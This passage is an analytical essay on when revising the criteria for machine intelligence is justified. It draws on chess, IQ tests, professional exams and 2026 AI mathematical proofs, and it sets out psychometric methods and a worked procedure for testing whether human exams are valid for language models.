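The timing of a reason for changing the criteria matters because anyone who knows the result can find some difference between the machine and a person. But we can't strictly require that the reason come before the result, since some reasons come to light only when a machine succeeds. For example, people can still take into account what they learned about search from Deep Blue in 1997. A reason given after the result has to be stronger in other respects.

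If a reason for changing the criteria doesn't depend on who passed, it concerns the test or how it was passed. For example, the objection that the candidate had already seen the questions applies to both students and models, whereas "it's only a machine" applies only to machines.

Predicting a failure is the most important of the five, because it gives the other side a chance to be proved right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask for even-handedness about odd failures, which also follows from the rule about averages.

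When a critic revises a criterion after a machine passes a test, stating what the pass does show keeps the critic from dismissing more of the result than the reason for the revision justifies. It also leaves a record of what the critic has conceded. If a critic revises ten criteria and concedes something real each time, the concessions may eventually add up to most of what the critic meant by intelligence.

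### Chess and IQ puzzles

Changing the criteria over chess was justified, although much of the reason for it emerged late. In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent. By 1990 John McCarthy, a founder of AI, was complaining that developers built chess programs to win competitions rather than to learn about intelligence, which he compared to geneticists racing fruit flies.

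When Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, a year before it won a match, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now saw that it didn't. He added that this did not make Kasparov a shallow thinker, and that one could get around deep thinking in chess much as one can fly without flapping wings. This was a candid way to revise a criterion, because he admitted his old belief, said what the machine had shown, and did not belittle the human achievement.

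His revision could also be tested. If search alone is enough to win at chess, programs built on search should keep improving at the game and remain unable to do anything else. Chess engines did just that for decades. If Deep Blue's successors had begun to talk about poetry, as Hofstadter once imagined, that would have been evidence against the revision. The modest correlation between chess skill and intelligence among young players suggests that chess has something to do with intelligence in people, and the match did not show otherwise.

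Sanghi and Dowe's short program reached an average human score on IQ puzzles in 2003, long before anyone gave an LLM the same kind of test, so critics who distrust an LLM's IQ score did not make up their reason afterwards. But the program showed only that narrow rules can earn such a score. The claim that an LLM earned its score that way goes further, and implies that the LLM will do badly on types of puzzle it has no rule for.

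The leading models do well on several kinds of written psychological test, which leaves much less support for the comparison with a thousand lines of code. A critic can still claim that an IQ score by itself proves little about a machine.

People may also be tempted to judge a model's successes and failures on IQ puzzles by different standards. Someone who dismisses a model's high score on written puzzles because psychologists made them for people can't then cite its low score on picture puzzles as proof that it can't reason, since the same objection applies to both scores.

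### Professional exams

Doctors had to do more than pass exams long before LLMs existed. Medical graduates who have passed the licensing exams still spend years treating patients under supervision before they practise alone, so it isn't a new demand to require supervised practice of a machine as well as exam marks. The same demand is harder to defend in law, because most American states let people practise without a supervised period once they have passed the bar exam. Someone who wanted more than a bar exam pass from a machine would have to point to the three years of law school that come first, and explain what students learn there that the exam doesn't test.

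Critics of exam results have made predictions that could be proved wrong. One was that if models got their marks by memorising questions, the marks would collapse when someone reworded the questions. Marks fell only modestly on average, though much further in law. The claim that the marks are mostly memory was therefore wrong in general but may be partly right for law, and critics who made it should acknowledge both.

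Bean and colleagues' experiment gave more support to the prediction that exam marks would overstate practical skill. In commenting on the result, Mahdi also credited the models with medical knowledge, as the fifth check requires.

However, those models date from 2024. If a critic discounts an exam because some models lacked a skill, that reason no longer applies to later models that have it. Suppose a large trial found that a current model took medical histories as well as doctors do. Its exam marks would then regain much of their value as evidence about models of that kind. A critic who then pointed to another part of a doctor's job would need a new reason to expect the model to fail at it.

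### Cleverness without intelligence

Mathematics is the hardest of the four cases, and the best-known revision comes from Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician. In a December 2025 post, Tao doubted that current tools could reach genuine artificial general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat improvised methods. These methods might be random or rely on brute computation, and they might be impossible to interpret or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. With strict checking to weed out wrong answers, they could still succeed at a growing range of tasks. Tao compared the mixed feelings this produces to learning how a magic trick works.

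Tao resolved the puzzle by suggesting that cleverness and intelligence are somewhat correlated in people but much less so in AI tools, which developers often optimise for cleverness. He did not mean this as a dismissal. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* mentions that he had recently spoken well of how AI sped up his own work.

Tao gave his reason before the great proofs of 2026 and said plainly what the machines' successes showed. Since he expected successes to spread, the proofs alone do not refute him. But successes can test his theory only if it rules some out. He named no task at which cleverness would fail, and his description of its methods is very broad. It covers opaque solutions as well as transparent ones that resemble something in the training data. It excludes only solutions that mathematicians can follow and that do not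 come from familiar tricks. If machines often produced those, "cleverness" would no longer describe the machines well.

By the autumn, mathematicians were reporting new ideas from AI systems. In September, Amit Sahai (2026) wrote in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that the systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas" and doing far more than calculating or speeding through arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 research papers at once. Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, saw "some tremendous ideas" in them, although he found the papers atrociously written and noted that some were wrong. These are the impressions of two experts, and neither counted how many of the results rest on a new idea. Still, someone who thinks that AI has only cleverness should not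 have expected these reports.

The most famous result of the year fits Tao's description much better. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Alpöge also tried to write a version for people to read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

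An unreadable proof may still contain good ideas that nobody has found. If mathematicians eventually reduce the Riemann proof to a few new ideas that they can use elsewhere, it will count against Tao's proposal. If they find only an enormous number of special cases, it will be the best example of cleverness so far.

### What Tao has said since

Terence Tao's opinion of AI models has risen quickly. In September 2024, he compared working with an OpenAI model to advising a mediocre graduate student, and in March 2026 he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics (Nicholson, 2026, *Terence Tao*).

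In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), from the same month, Klowden and Tao wrote that deep conjectures were out of reach of a completely autonomous AI for now. They expected AI to help greatly with such conjectures before long, but said they would still hesitate to describe that help as genuinely intelligent thought. They named one marker that still separated people from machines, the ability to explain and defend the creative process behind a proof or an artwork, and asked whether everyone would have to move the goalposts again if machines acquired that too.

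The limit they described held for about half a year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) told an audience at the California Institute of Technology in October that people could now get solutions to many open problems from AI, increasingly often without special expertise.

Klowden and Tao had described the limit as temporary, and had said before the breakthroughs that solving deep conjectures would not settle the question of intelligence for them. Their position is therefore at least consistent, though one could call it a retreat. Ruling out a result in advance is reasonable only if one also says what would count. Their marker does this, because a future model might well explain convincingly how it found a proof.

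Since then Tao has spoken mostly about why mathematics suits machines well. In his October lecture he gave three reasons. A computer can check a proof, a proof needs no experiment or contact with the physical world, and AI can train on a huge amount of good mathematical writing. He finds AI inadequate for tasks that lack one or more of these features. At Harvard in November, he said that mathematics is among the hardest subjects for people but "almost the easiest task for AI to do" (FAS Current, *In a dark moment for mathematics*, 2026). After the Riemann proof, Kit Yates wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that AI had overtaken people in arguably the most difficult of mental endeavours. They can both be right, since Yates was ranking tasks by how hard people find them.

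Tao also told the Harvard audience that AI still cannot write a good textbook. This sounds like the habit Chen and colleagues complain about, of predicting that machines will fail at the next task, but Tao's three features let anyone predict which tasks machines should master late, and those predictions can be proved wrong. The weak results with medical patients fit Tao's theory, because nobody can check the advice at once. Essay writing fits it less well, because models learned to write passable essays early even though no computer can tell a good essay from a bad one. Most intelligent people could not write a good textbook either, so this failure is weak evidence about general intelligence.

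### Was understanding always the point?

Other mathematicians have responded to the proofs by saying that solving problems was only ever a means to an end. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Tao posted on his blog. They wrote that solving a famous problem had been a sure sign of new insights, but that the real goal is conceptual understanding, and solutions are a tool and a proxy for it. Tao added in his October lecture that the proxy was largely accurate when proofs were scarce, but has become misaligned now that they are abundant.

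In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain why producing a proof is no longer a reliable sign of understanding. They distinguish a logical proof, a chain of steps that a machine can verify, from an intelligible proof, an argument that lets mathematicians see why a theorem is true and use the idea elsewhere. The two went together in the past because no mathematician could construct a very complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. A machine may be able to construct one without grasping them.

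This revision does well on most counts. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians want understanding from proofs, and *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) used a similar remark of his as a motto in April, months before the autumn proofs. De Toffoli and Duede also apply the standard to people. They recall that in 1993 two mathematicians criticised Thurston for the opposite fault, announcing a great insight without a complete enough proof and so creating a roadblock for others. In September they predicted that AI could produce formal proofs with no intelligible proof attached. Ten weeks later, the Riemann proof was an example.

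De Toffoli and Duede go too far in denying that AI "really" solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a very large number of cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because it gave them so little insight, but they did not say the problem was still open. After the Riemann proof, the two philosophers wrote *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). The magazine that published it advertised a "radical new definition" of proof. A radical new definition that appears just after a machine has met the old one looks like an evasion, even when the reasoning behind it is decades old. It would be simpler to say that the machine has proved the theorem and that mathematicians do not yet understand why it is true.

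What mathematics is for is a separate question from what a proof shows about whoever produced it. Mathematicians may decide to reward understanding more than solutions, and they seem ready to apply that standard to their own work. Radar Digital's *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI* (2026) reports plans for a journal that would value understanding above being first with a proof. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit that mathematicians used to get for new proofs. These proposals don't judge whether machines are intelligent. They become an evasion only if someone who had treated great proofs as the mark of intelligence is asked what a machine's proof shows about the machine, and talks about the purpose of mathematics instead.

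People had made commitments about mathematics beforehand. In late August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", and said their results that summer, including a published attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis, illustrated their limitations as well as their abilities. To its credit, that judgment was specific enough to be wrong, and the autumn's results have refuted it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that for three decades people named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other problem as one whose solution would give advance warning of dangerously capable AI. One could suspect that the famous problems AI had solved earlier happened to be easy for it, but nobody can say that about a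 problem people had singled out beforehand. However, they had singled it out as a sign of power at anything a computer can test, and on Yudkowsky's own account that is what the proof shows.

### No single scale, no fixed goal

Some philosophers think both sides are arguing about a goal that never existed. Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind in Vienna, told Arnold (2026, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*) that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. The word is evaluative, like "moral" or "rational". We use it to praise how someone thinks or acts, and what earns the praise depends on the situation. Someone who reasons poorly in mathematics may be good at sensing what other people feel, and we call that intelligence too. In Crane's view, people who reserve the word for performance on IQ tests have merely stipulated a narrow meaning. He concludes that no single scale could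 rank people, machines and animals, and that superintelligence does not exist.

*Turing cycles*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about human-level intelligence, calling it a tangle of related abilities. The claim that AI already has it may therefore be true in one sense and false in another. On this view, critics over the last 70 years kept discovering that each task tested only one of these abilities, so they were not moving a fixed goal. The view is also awkward for people who announce that machines have reached human-level intelligence, because there is no single point at which that happens.

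Crane is right that nobody has found a scale common to people and machines, and the failures of measurement invariance support him. Within each group, though, the scale is more than a stipulation, because researchers discovered that scores on different tests correlate positively (the positive manifold), first in people and later among LLMs.

His conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow either. Suppose we score a machine and a person on n abilities and add up the scores with weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative and at least one above zero. Nobody can say which weights are correct, and as long as each side is better at something, the ranking depends on them. But if the machine's score mᵢ is higher than the person's score pᵢ on every ability, then

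w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ > w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ

whatever the weights are. A machine that surpassed people at everything would rank above them on every possible scale, so it would not matter that no scale is the right one. Crane's point has force today because machines are so uneven, and it will lose force as the gaps close.

Crane also has a separate reason for denying that AI systems have minds. He thinks a mind requires a single point of view on the world, which an LLM answering hundreds of thousands of people at once lacks. Someone who holds this view has not changed their criteria in response to AI's successes, because they never treated success at tasks as a criterion. But they too should say what would change their mind. Would a system have a point of view if it had a single continuous memory and dealt with one person for years? One could also reply that each conversation with an LLM already has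 its own point of view. If no arrangement of hardware and memory would change their mind, no evidence could count against their claim, just as none could count against the sceptic's.

People who deny only that there is a single scale of intelligence have an easier task, because they can still accept, like Crane, that there are real questions about cognitive capacities. They can drop the word "intelligence" and ask whether a machine can plan, learn a new skill from a few examples or notice what a person wants. But they still have to say in advance what a machine would have to do to convince them that it has each capacity.

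## What tests could settle the question for machines?

Several researchers have said in advance what a machine would have to do to convince them. Their proposals differ most in how they treat correlation. Some test so much that little is left to infer, others rely on the correlations found in people, and a few try to measure correlations in machines.

### Passing every test

In 1973 Allen Newell complained that psychologists were studying small pieces of the mind and that nobody was putting the pieces together. One remedy he considered was to take a single complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it. Another was to build one program that could perform many different tasks by following the instructions for each. For the tasks, he suggested a standard intelligence test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale.

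Selmer Bringsjord, who tells this history in *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), turned the neglected suggestion into a research programme. Bringsjord and Schimanski's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2003) had already proposed this programme as the right answer to the question in its title. In its simplest form, the programme counts a machine as intelligent if and only if it does very well on every established and validated intelligence test. Bringsjord's fuller version requires at least solid performance, but on a wider range of tests that includes artistic and literary creativity and mechanical ability.

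Using a broad range of tests is meant to avoid mistaking skill at one kind of puzzle for intelligence. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" Evans, who wrote it, noted that people often regarded such puzzles as the touchstone of human intelligence. The program could do nothing else. Bringsjord contrasts two views of intelligence. Spearman thought it was a narrow capacity that abstract puzzles draw on most fully, while the psychologist Louis Thurstone thought it consisted in solving a broad range of problems. The Wechsler test suits Thurstone's view. In one part, an examiner might ask why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic.

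If a machine passed every test on the list, there would be little left to infer about the listed abilities, because each would have its own test. But calling the tests "validated" still relies on human correlations, since psychologists validated them on people. If a machine can pass one of them by a shortcut, it may be able to pass many that way. The list also omits whatever all people can do, as Davis observed of exams. Unless someone fixes the list on a certain date, critics can always add to it.

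### Detterman's challenge and the reply

In February 2011 IBM's computer Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In response, Detterman (2011) offered in *A challenge to Watson* to have experts on human intelligence construct a unique battery of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score. The challenge had two levels. At the first level, programmers could give the computer data along with algorithms written after the fact to organise it. At the second, they had to provide all the algorithms before the computer received any data, and the computer then had to organise the information by itself, as people do.

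In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe the levels slightly differently from Detterman, saying that programmers know in advance what types of question the test will contain at the first level but not at the second. An LLM arguably meets Detterman's own condition for the second level, even if its training text is full of IQ puzzles, because developers fix the training algorithm first and the network then organises the text by itself. It would fail the condition as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe it, because its developers know what IQ puzzles look like.

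Detterman's second level guards against coaching, but an IQ score would still compare the computer with people. To conclude anything about the computer's other abilities from that score, one would have to assume that its abilities correlate as human abilities do.

Dowe was one of the two researchers behind the short program that scored near the human average on several IQ tests. He and Hernández-Orallo report that it was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. The program scored at chance on question types for which it had no rule, but it passed tests it had not seen beforehand, which brought it close to the second level.

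Experts could easily have put together a set of tests that the average person passes and this program fails, but they would have needed a new set as soon as programmers improved the program. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA separates people from current machines, and its designers replace it when machines learn to solve it, but nobody thinks it measures intelligence. IQ questions chosen because machines fail them would not measure it either.

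A test's g loading in people is a poor guide to whether a machine needs general ability to pass it, so using only tests with high g loadings and leaving the rest to specialised machines would not avoid this problem. Completing a number series has a high g loading in people, but a student's program could do it. Machines of the time struggled to read distorted letters, a task that presumably has a very low g loading.

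Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to derive difficulty from mathematics instead. Hernández-Orallo had helped design such a test, the C-test, which asks people to continue a sequence. Its designers defined a sequence's complexity, k, as roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 7, 10, 13, 16 is simple because a program can generate it by starting at 7 and repeatedly adding 3. This complexity can be determined without averaging over a population of machines. The designers used sequences with k between 7 and 14 because those below 7 looked trivial and those above 14 were very hard.

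People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the student's program scored slightly better than people on it. Some simple algorithms could outscore people even on a diverse set of new, randomly generated tasks. These results show that although mathematics can establish how hard a sequence is, it can't establish whether a machine that continues hard sequences can do anything else.

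Their long-term goal was a universal test, valid for people, animals and machines of any kind, and they expected developing it to take decades. They accepted that testers who know what kind of machine they are testing can use a more specialised test. That exception now covers most cases of interest, because most disputes about machine intelligence are about LLMs.

### Scoring each ability separately

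*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent proposal. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analysis. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and each of those into narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze. The tests cover ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and leave out physical ones such as dexterity and touch.

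| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
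| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are now out of date, and there seems to be no official update. In August 2026 the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 scores. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 would not have raised the total, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. A later model can score above 57% only by doing better where GPT-5 fell short, for instance by remembering last week's conversation or making up fewer facts.

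The proposal answers the complaint about moving goalposts by publishing a fixed standard. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, helped write it, so people on different sides of the dispute have accepted one standard in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cautions that although psychologists developed the theory without machines in mind, Hendrycks and colleagues decided how to adapt and weight the tests and what counts as passing.

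The single total is the weakest part. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system with 90% of the marks for speed and none for storing memories. Speed alone earns it 9 points out of 100, though a system that can't retain new information may not be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging treats the abilities as independent and lets strength in one make up for the complete absence of another. Averaging does little harm when testing people, because someone who is strong in one ability is usually strong in others, but two machines with the same total could have almost entirely different strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the scores for every ability.

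Their method removes the need for correlation between the ten abilities. The table scores GPT-5's mathematics and memory storage separately, so nobody has to guess one from the other. But within each ability, examiners still use a few tasks to judge the rest. GPT-5 got all 4 points for transcribing speech and none for phonetic coding, which involves hearing the separate sounds in words. We would expect a person who can write down a whole lecture to know whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, half marks for induction and none for working out an unstated rule from feedback.

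The grouping of skills into abilities also comes from research on people. Psychologists count phonetic coding and musical judgment as parts of auditory processing because of how human scores correlate, whereas Ilić and Gignac found that LLMs' scores did not group into the theory's categories. Testing each ability separately therefore still assumes that performance on some tasks within an ability predicts performance on others. But this is progress, because inferring from some geometry problems to others is much safer than inferring from geometry to memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient, and advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar ones. The drawback is that graders have to judge when a model has really solved a task, and two graders may give different scores.

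The separate scores help expose what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store memories may reread a very long record of earlier work each time it answers. People also make up for limited memory by keeping notebooks, but Hendrycks and colleagues predict that the model's workaround will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Researchers can test this prediction by setting such tasks.

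### Measuring the correlations on machines

If we cannot assume that correlations found in people hold for machines, we have to measure them on machines. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, recommend three stages. Researchers identify the abilities that explain a system's performance, write questions that test each ability and nothing irrelevant, and check whether the scores are consistent and predict other outcomes. For an AI medical assistant, they might measure communication skills and check whether the scores predict user satisfaction.

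Wang and colleagues write that if a system excelled at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, we could confidently predict its performance as a medical assistant without testing it on specific tasks. That would be true only if someone had already shown that scores for those abilities predict success with patients. The models that Bean and colleagues tested named a relevant condition in almost every written case, but people who used the models did no better than people who didn't.

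An Oxford thesis by Kearns, released in 2026, offers the most explicit statistical method so far. It starts by requiring that benchmarks meant to measure the same ability correlate with one another, and that they correlate less with benchmarks for other abilities. If a mathematics benchmark correlates just as well with history trivia as with another mathematics benchmark, we have no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

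Kearns calls the method the structured capabilities model. It has two equations:

adjusted score = loading × ability + error

ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The remainder is how much better or worse a language model is than its size would suggest. A task can depend on several abilities, in which case their contributions add up. The score needs adjusting because accuracy does not rise in a straight line. On a question with five options, even a model that knows nothing gets 20% right, and no model can exceed 100%. Kearns therefore assumes an S-shaped curve,

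accuracy = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(ability − β)))

where c is the accuracy from guessing, β is the task's difficulty and α is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. When a model's ability equals the difficulty of a five-option task, its accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60%. Kearns works backwards along this curve from accuracy to the adjusted score.

Of the two rival methods, ordinary factor analysis allows for error but ignores scale, while the method of Ruan and colleagues includes scale but uses principal components, which have no error term. If some models lose marks on one task because they mishandle its answer format, the second method treats the formatting problem as part of their ability.

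Kearns compared the three methods on the 4,395 models and 19 tasks described earlier. The structured model fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis, on measures that penalise needless complexity, and the dominant factor that Kearns attributes to size disappeared. Kearns also left out some tasks, estimated the models' abilities from the rest and predicted the missing scores. The structured model's predictions were more accurate than those of Ruan and colleagues' method. The second result is more impressive, because a flexible enough statistical model can fit almost any scores used to build it but may still fail to predict new ones.

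The method has so far been tried only on a narrow sample. All the tasks were multiple-choice questions from one collection, BIG-Bench Hard, and all the models were publicly downloadable. The leaderboard that supplied the scores closed in March 2025 because its organisers thought its benchmarks no longer tested what newer models could do. Kearns's analysis also included no human test-takers. The results therefore support predicting LLMs' scores on one task from their scores on another, but cannot show that a model and a person with the same score have the same ability.

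### Methods from research on infants and animals

Statistics on scores cannot reveal a shortcut that works on every question in a test. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to look for such shortcuts, because they can't ask their subjects how they reached an answer. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of a 2025 lecture, Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers should adopt these psychologists' methods.

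The classic case is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered questions about arithmetic, clocks and playing cards by tapping his hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to judge when to stop tapping. Harder sums would not have exposed this, because Hans would have got those right too.

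Researchers should be equally suspicious of explanations they like. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants later reached for the helper. The team concluded that infants prefer those who help. Five years later another team noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce after being hindered instead, the infants' preference changed, and when it bounced in both scenes, they chose each character about equally often. The first team's lead author replied that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

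Mitchell finds this kind of exchange common in psychology and rare in AI. A control condition for a machine removes one suspected shortcut and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. For example, if a model might be using the rulers in photographs to identify skin cancer, researchers could remove the rulers.

Another test is to vary the questions. Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT-3 and some later GPT models on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" They then gave the models and people the same kind of puzzle using alphabets with some letters reordered or replaced by symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but anyone can run the same comparison on new ones.

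Mitchell's group also looked at how models reach correct answers. They gave three reasoning models and some people simple puzzles about grids of coloured squares, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. One model ignored the shapes and did arithmetic on the digits that stood for colours in the text it received.

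I would not call that cheating, because the model had only the digits to work with. Researchers can test for it by assigning different digits to the colours, which should make a model fail if it relies on arithmetic but not if it has found the intended rule.

Controls can also reveal hidden ability. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants under about nine months did not know that a covered toy still exists, because they don't search for it. Later researchers argued that the infants may know this but forget to look, or be unable to coordinate the movements. When Mitchell's group presented the grid puzzles as pictures, the models did badly, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then misjudged the grid's size. Counting only correct grids would make the models look worse at reasoning than they were.

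Last, Mitchell recommends studying wrong answers. One analysis found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a more likely answer, which reflects its training to predict text. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows how to study errors on a larger scale. The researchers wrote down a winning strategy for each of a set of unfamiliar games, then used AI tools to compare the two models' recorded reasoning with that strategy and find where the models went wrong. Researchers could use the results of such a comparison to design the next control condition.

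### A procedure for one exam

No standard procedure exists for deciding whether a human exam is valid for machines, but these proposals can be combined into one:

1. State the claim that the exam result is supposed to support.
2. Choose abilities that the claim implies and the exam does not test.
3. Publish a prediction about them, and the result that would refute it.
4. Test many systems and many people on fresh questions.
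5. Compare the loadings and intercepts of the two groups.
6. Report where the inference from the exam holds and where it fails.

Someone might claim, to use invented figures, that LLMs averaging 80 on an accountancy exam can do a junior accountant's work as well as people with the same average. This claim needs a further test because it goes beyond reporting the score, and it is specific enough to refute, whereas "the models understand accountancy" is too vague.

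An accounting exam gives candidates all the facts they need. Junior accountants must also sort out a shop's disorganised accounts, find false invoices among real ones, and advise clients who forget to mention important facts. Tests for machines should include tasks like these, and sceptics should help choose them so that neither side can dismiss them later.

Researchers first test people to learn how their exam scores relate to their scores on the other tasks. Suppose that, ignoring chance errors, people score 60 + 10a on the exam, 50 + 8a on the books, 40 + 12a on the invoices and 55 + 9a with clients, where a is ability measured in human standard deviations from the average. People who average 80 on the exam have an ability of +2, so they should average 66 on the books, 64 on the invoices and 73 with clients. The researchers publish the prediction that models averaging 80 on the exam will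 come within 5 points of these figures. A bigger gap on any task refutes the claim for that task.

The researchers then test 60 models and 400 people on cases written after the models' training ended. Both groups may use the same reference books and software. The clients are actors who don't know the right advice, so they cannot give it away as Hans's questioners did. Some cases appear twice, with different names and layout but the same accounting. Slight variants of the same model count as one.

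Suppose the models average 80 on the exam, 58 on the books, 52 on the invoices and 46 with clients. The last three scores fall short by 8, 12 and 27 points, so the claim fails on all three tasks. However, a comparison of loadings and intercepts shows that the exam may still have some value.

| Task | People | Models | Models' average | Ability implied by the human formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 60 + 10a | 70 + 10a | 80 | +2 |
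| Books | 50 + 8a | 50 + 8a | 58 | +1 |
| Invoices | 40 + 12a | 40 + 12a | 52 | +1 |
| Clients | 55 + 9a | 44 + 2a | 46 | −1 |

The books and the invoices both put the average model's ability at +1, so the researchers use them as the common yardstick. By that yardstick, models score 10 points higher on the exam than people of equal ability. The exam's loading is the same in both groups, so a higher mark still indicates a better model, and an employer can subtract 10 points before comparing a model with a person. Subtracting a fixed number of points doesn't work for client advice, because the loading there is 2 for models and 9 for people, so models that are much better at paperwork are hardly any better at giving advice.

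The researchers can report that the exam is a usable guide to paperwork after the subtraction, but a poor guide to work with clients. Because they chose the subtraction after seeing the results, they need to test it on a later group of models. If those models average 90 on the exam but don't average 66 on the books and 64 on the invoices, the subtraction was wrong.

All this takes time and money. If each person works for six hours, the human half of the study needs 2,400 hours. If all 460 candidates advise five clients and two accountants spend 15 minutes marking each conversation, the marking takes another 1,150 hours. Developers of leading models could easily afford this, but they may have released new models by the time the results appear. The researchers also have to write new cases each time they repeat the study, because developers may train on the old ones.

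Finding enough models may be harder than funding the study. If two scores correlate at 0.7 among 60 models, the true correlation could be between about 0.54 and 0.81, so the study would detect only large differences in loadings. Few developers build leading models independently, and adding older models to enlarge the sample would bring back the effects of size and date.

Some questions would remain open even with unlimited money. The comparison of abilities assumes that the books and invoices are fair to both groups. If the models' memory helped them equally on both, their real ability would be lower than +1, but the table would look the same. The finding that the models did worse with clients than people did does not depend on this assumption, because it compares only observed scores. The results also apply only to models like those tested, and training a model on thousands of conversations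 with clients might completely change the last row. Someone who agrees with Block that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers could accept every number in the table and still want to examine how the models work internally.
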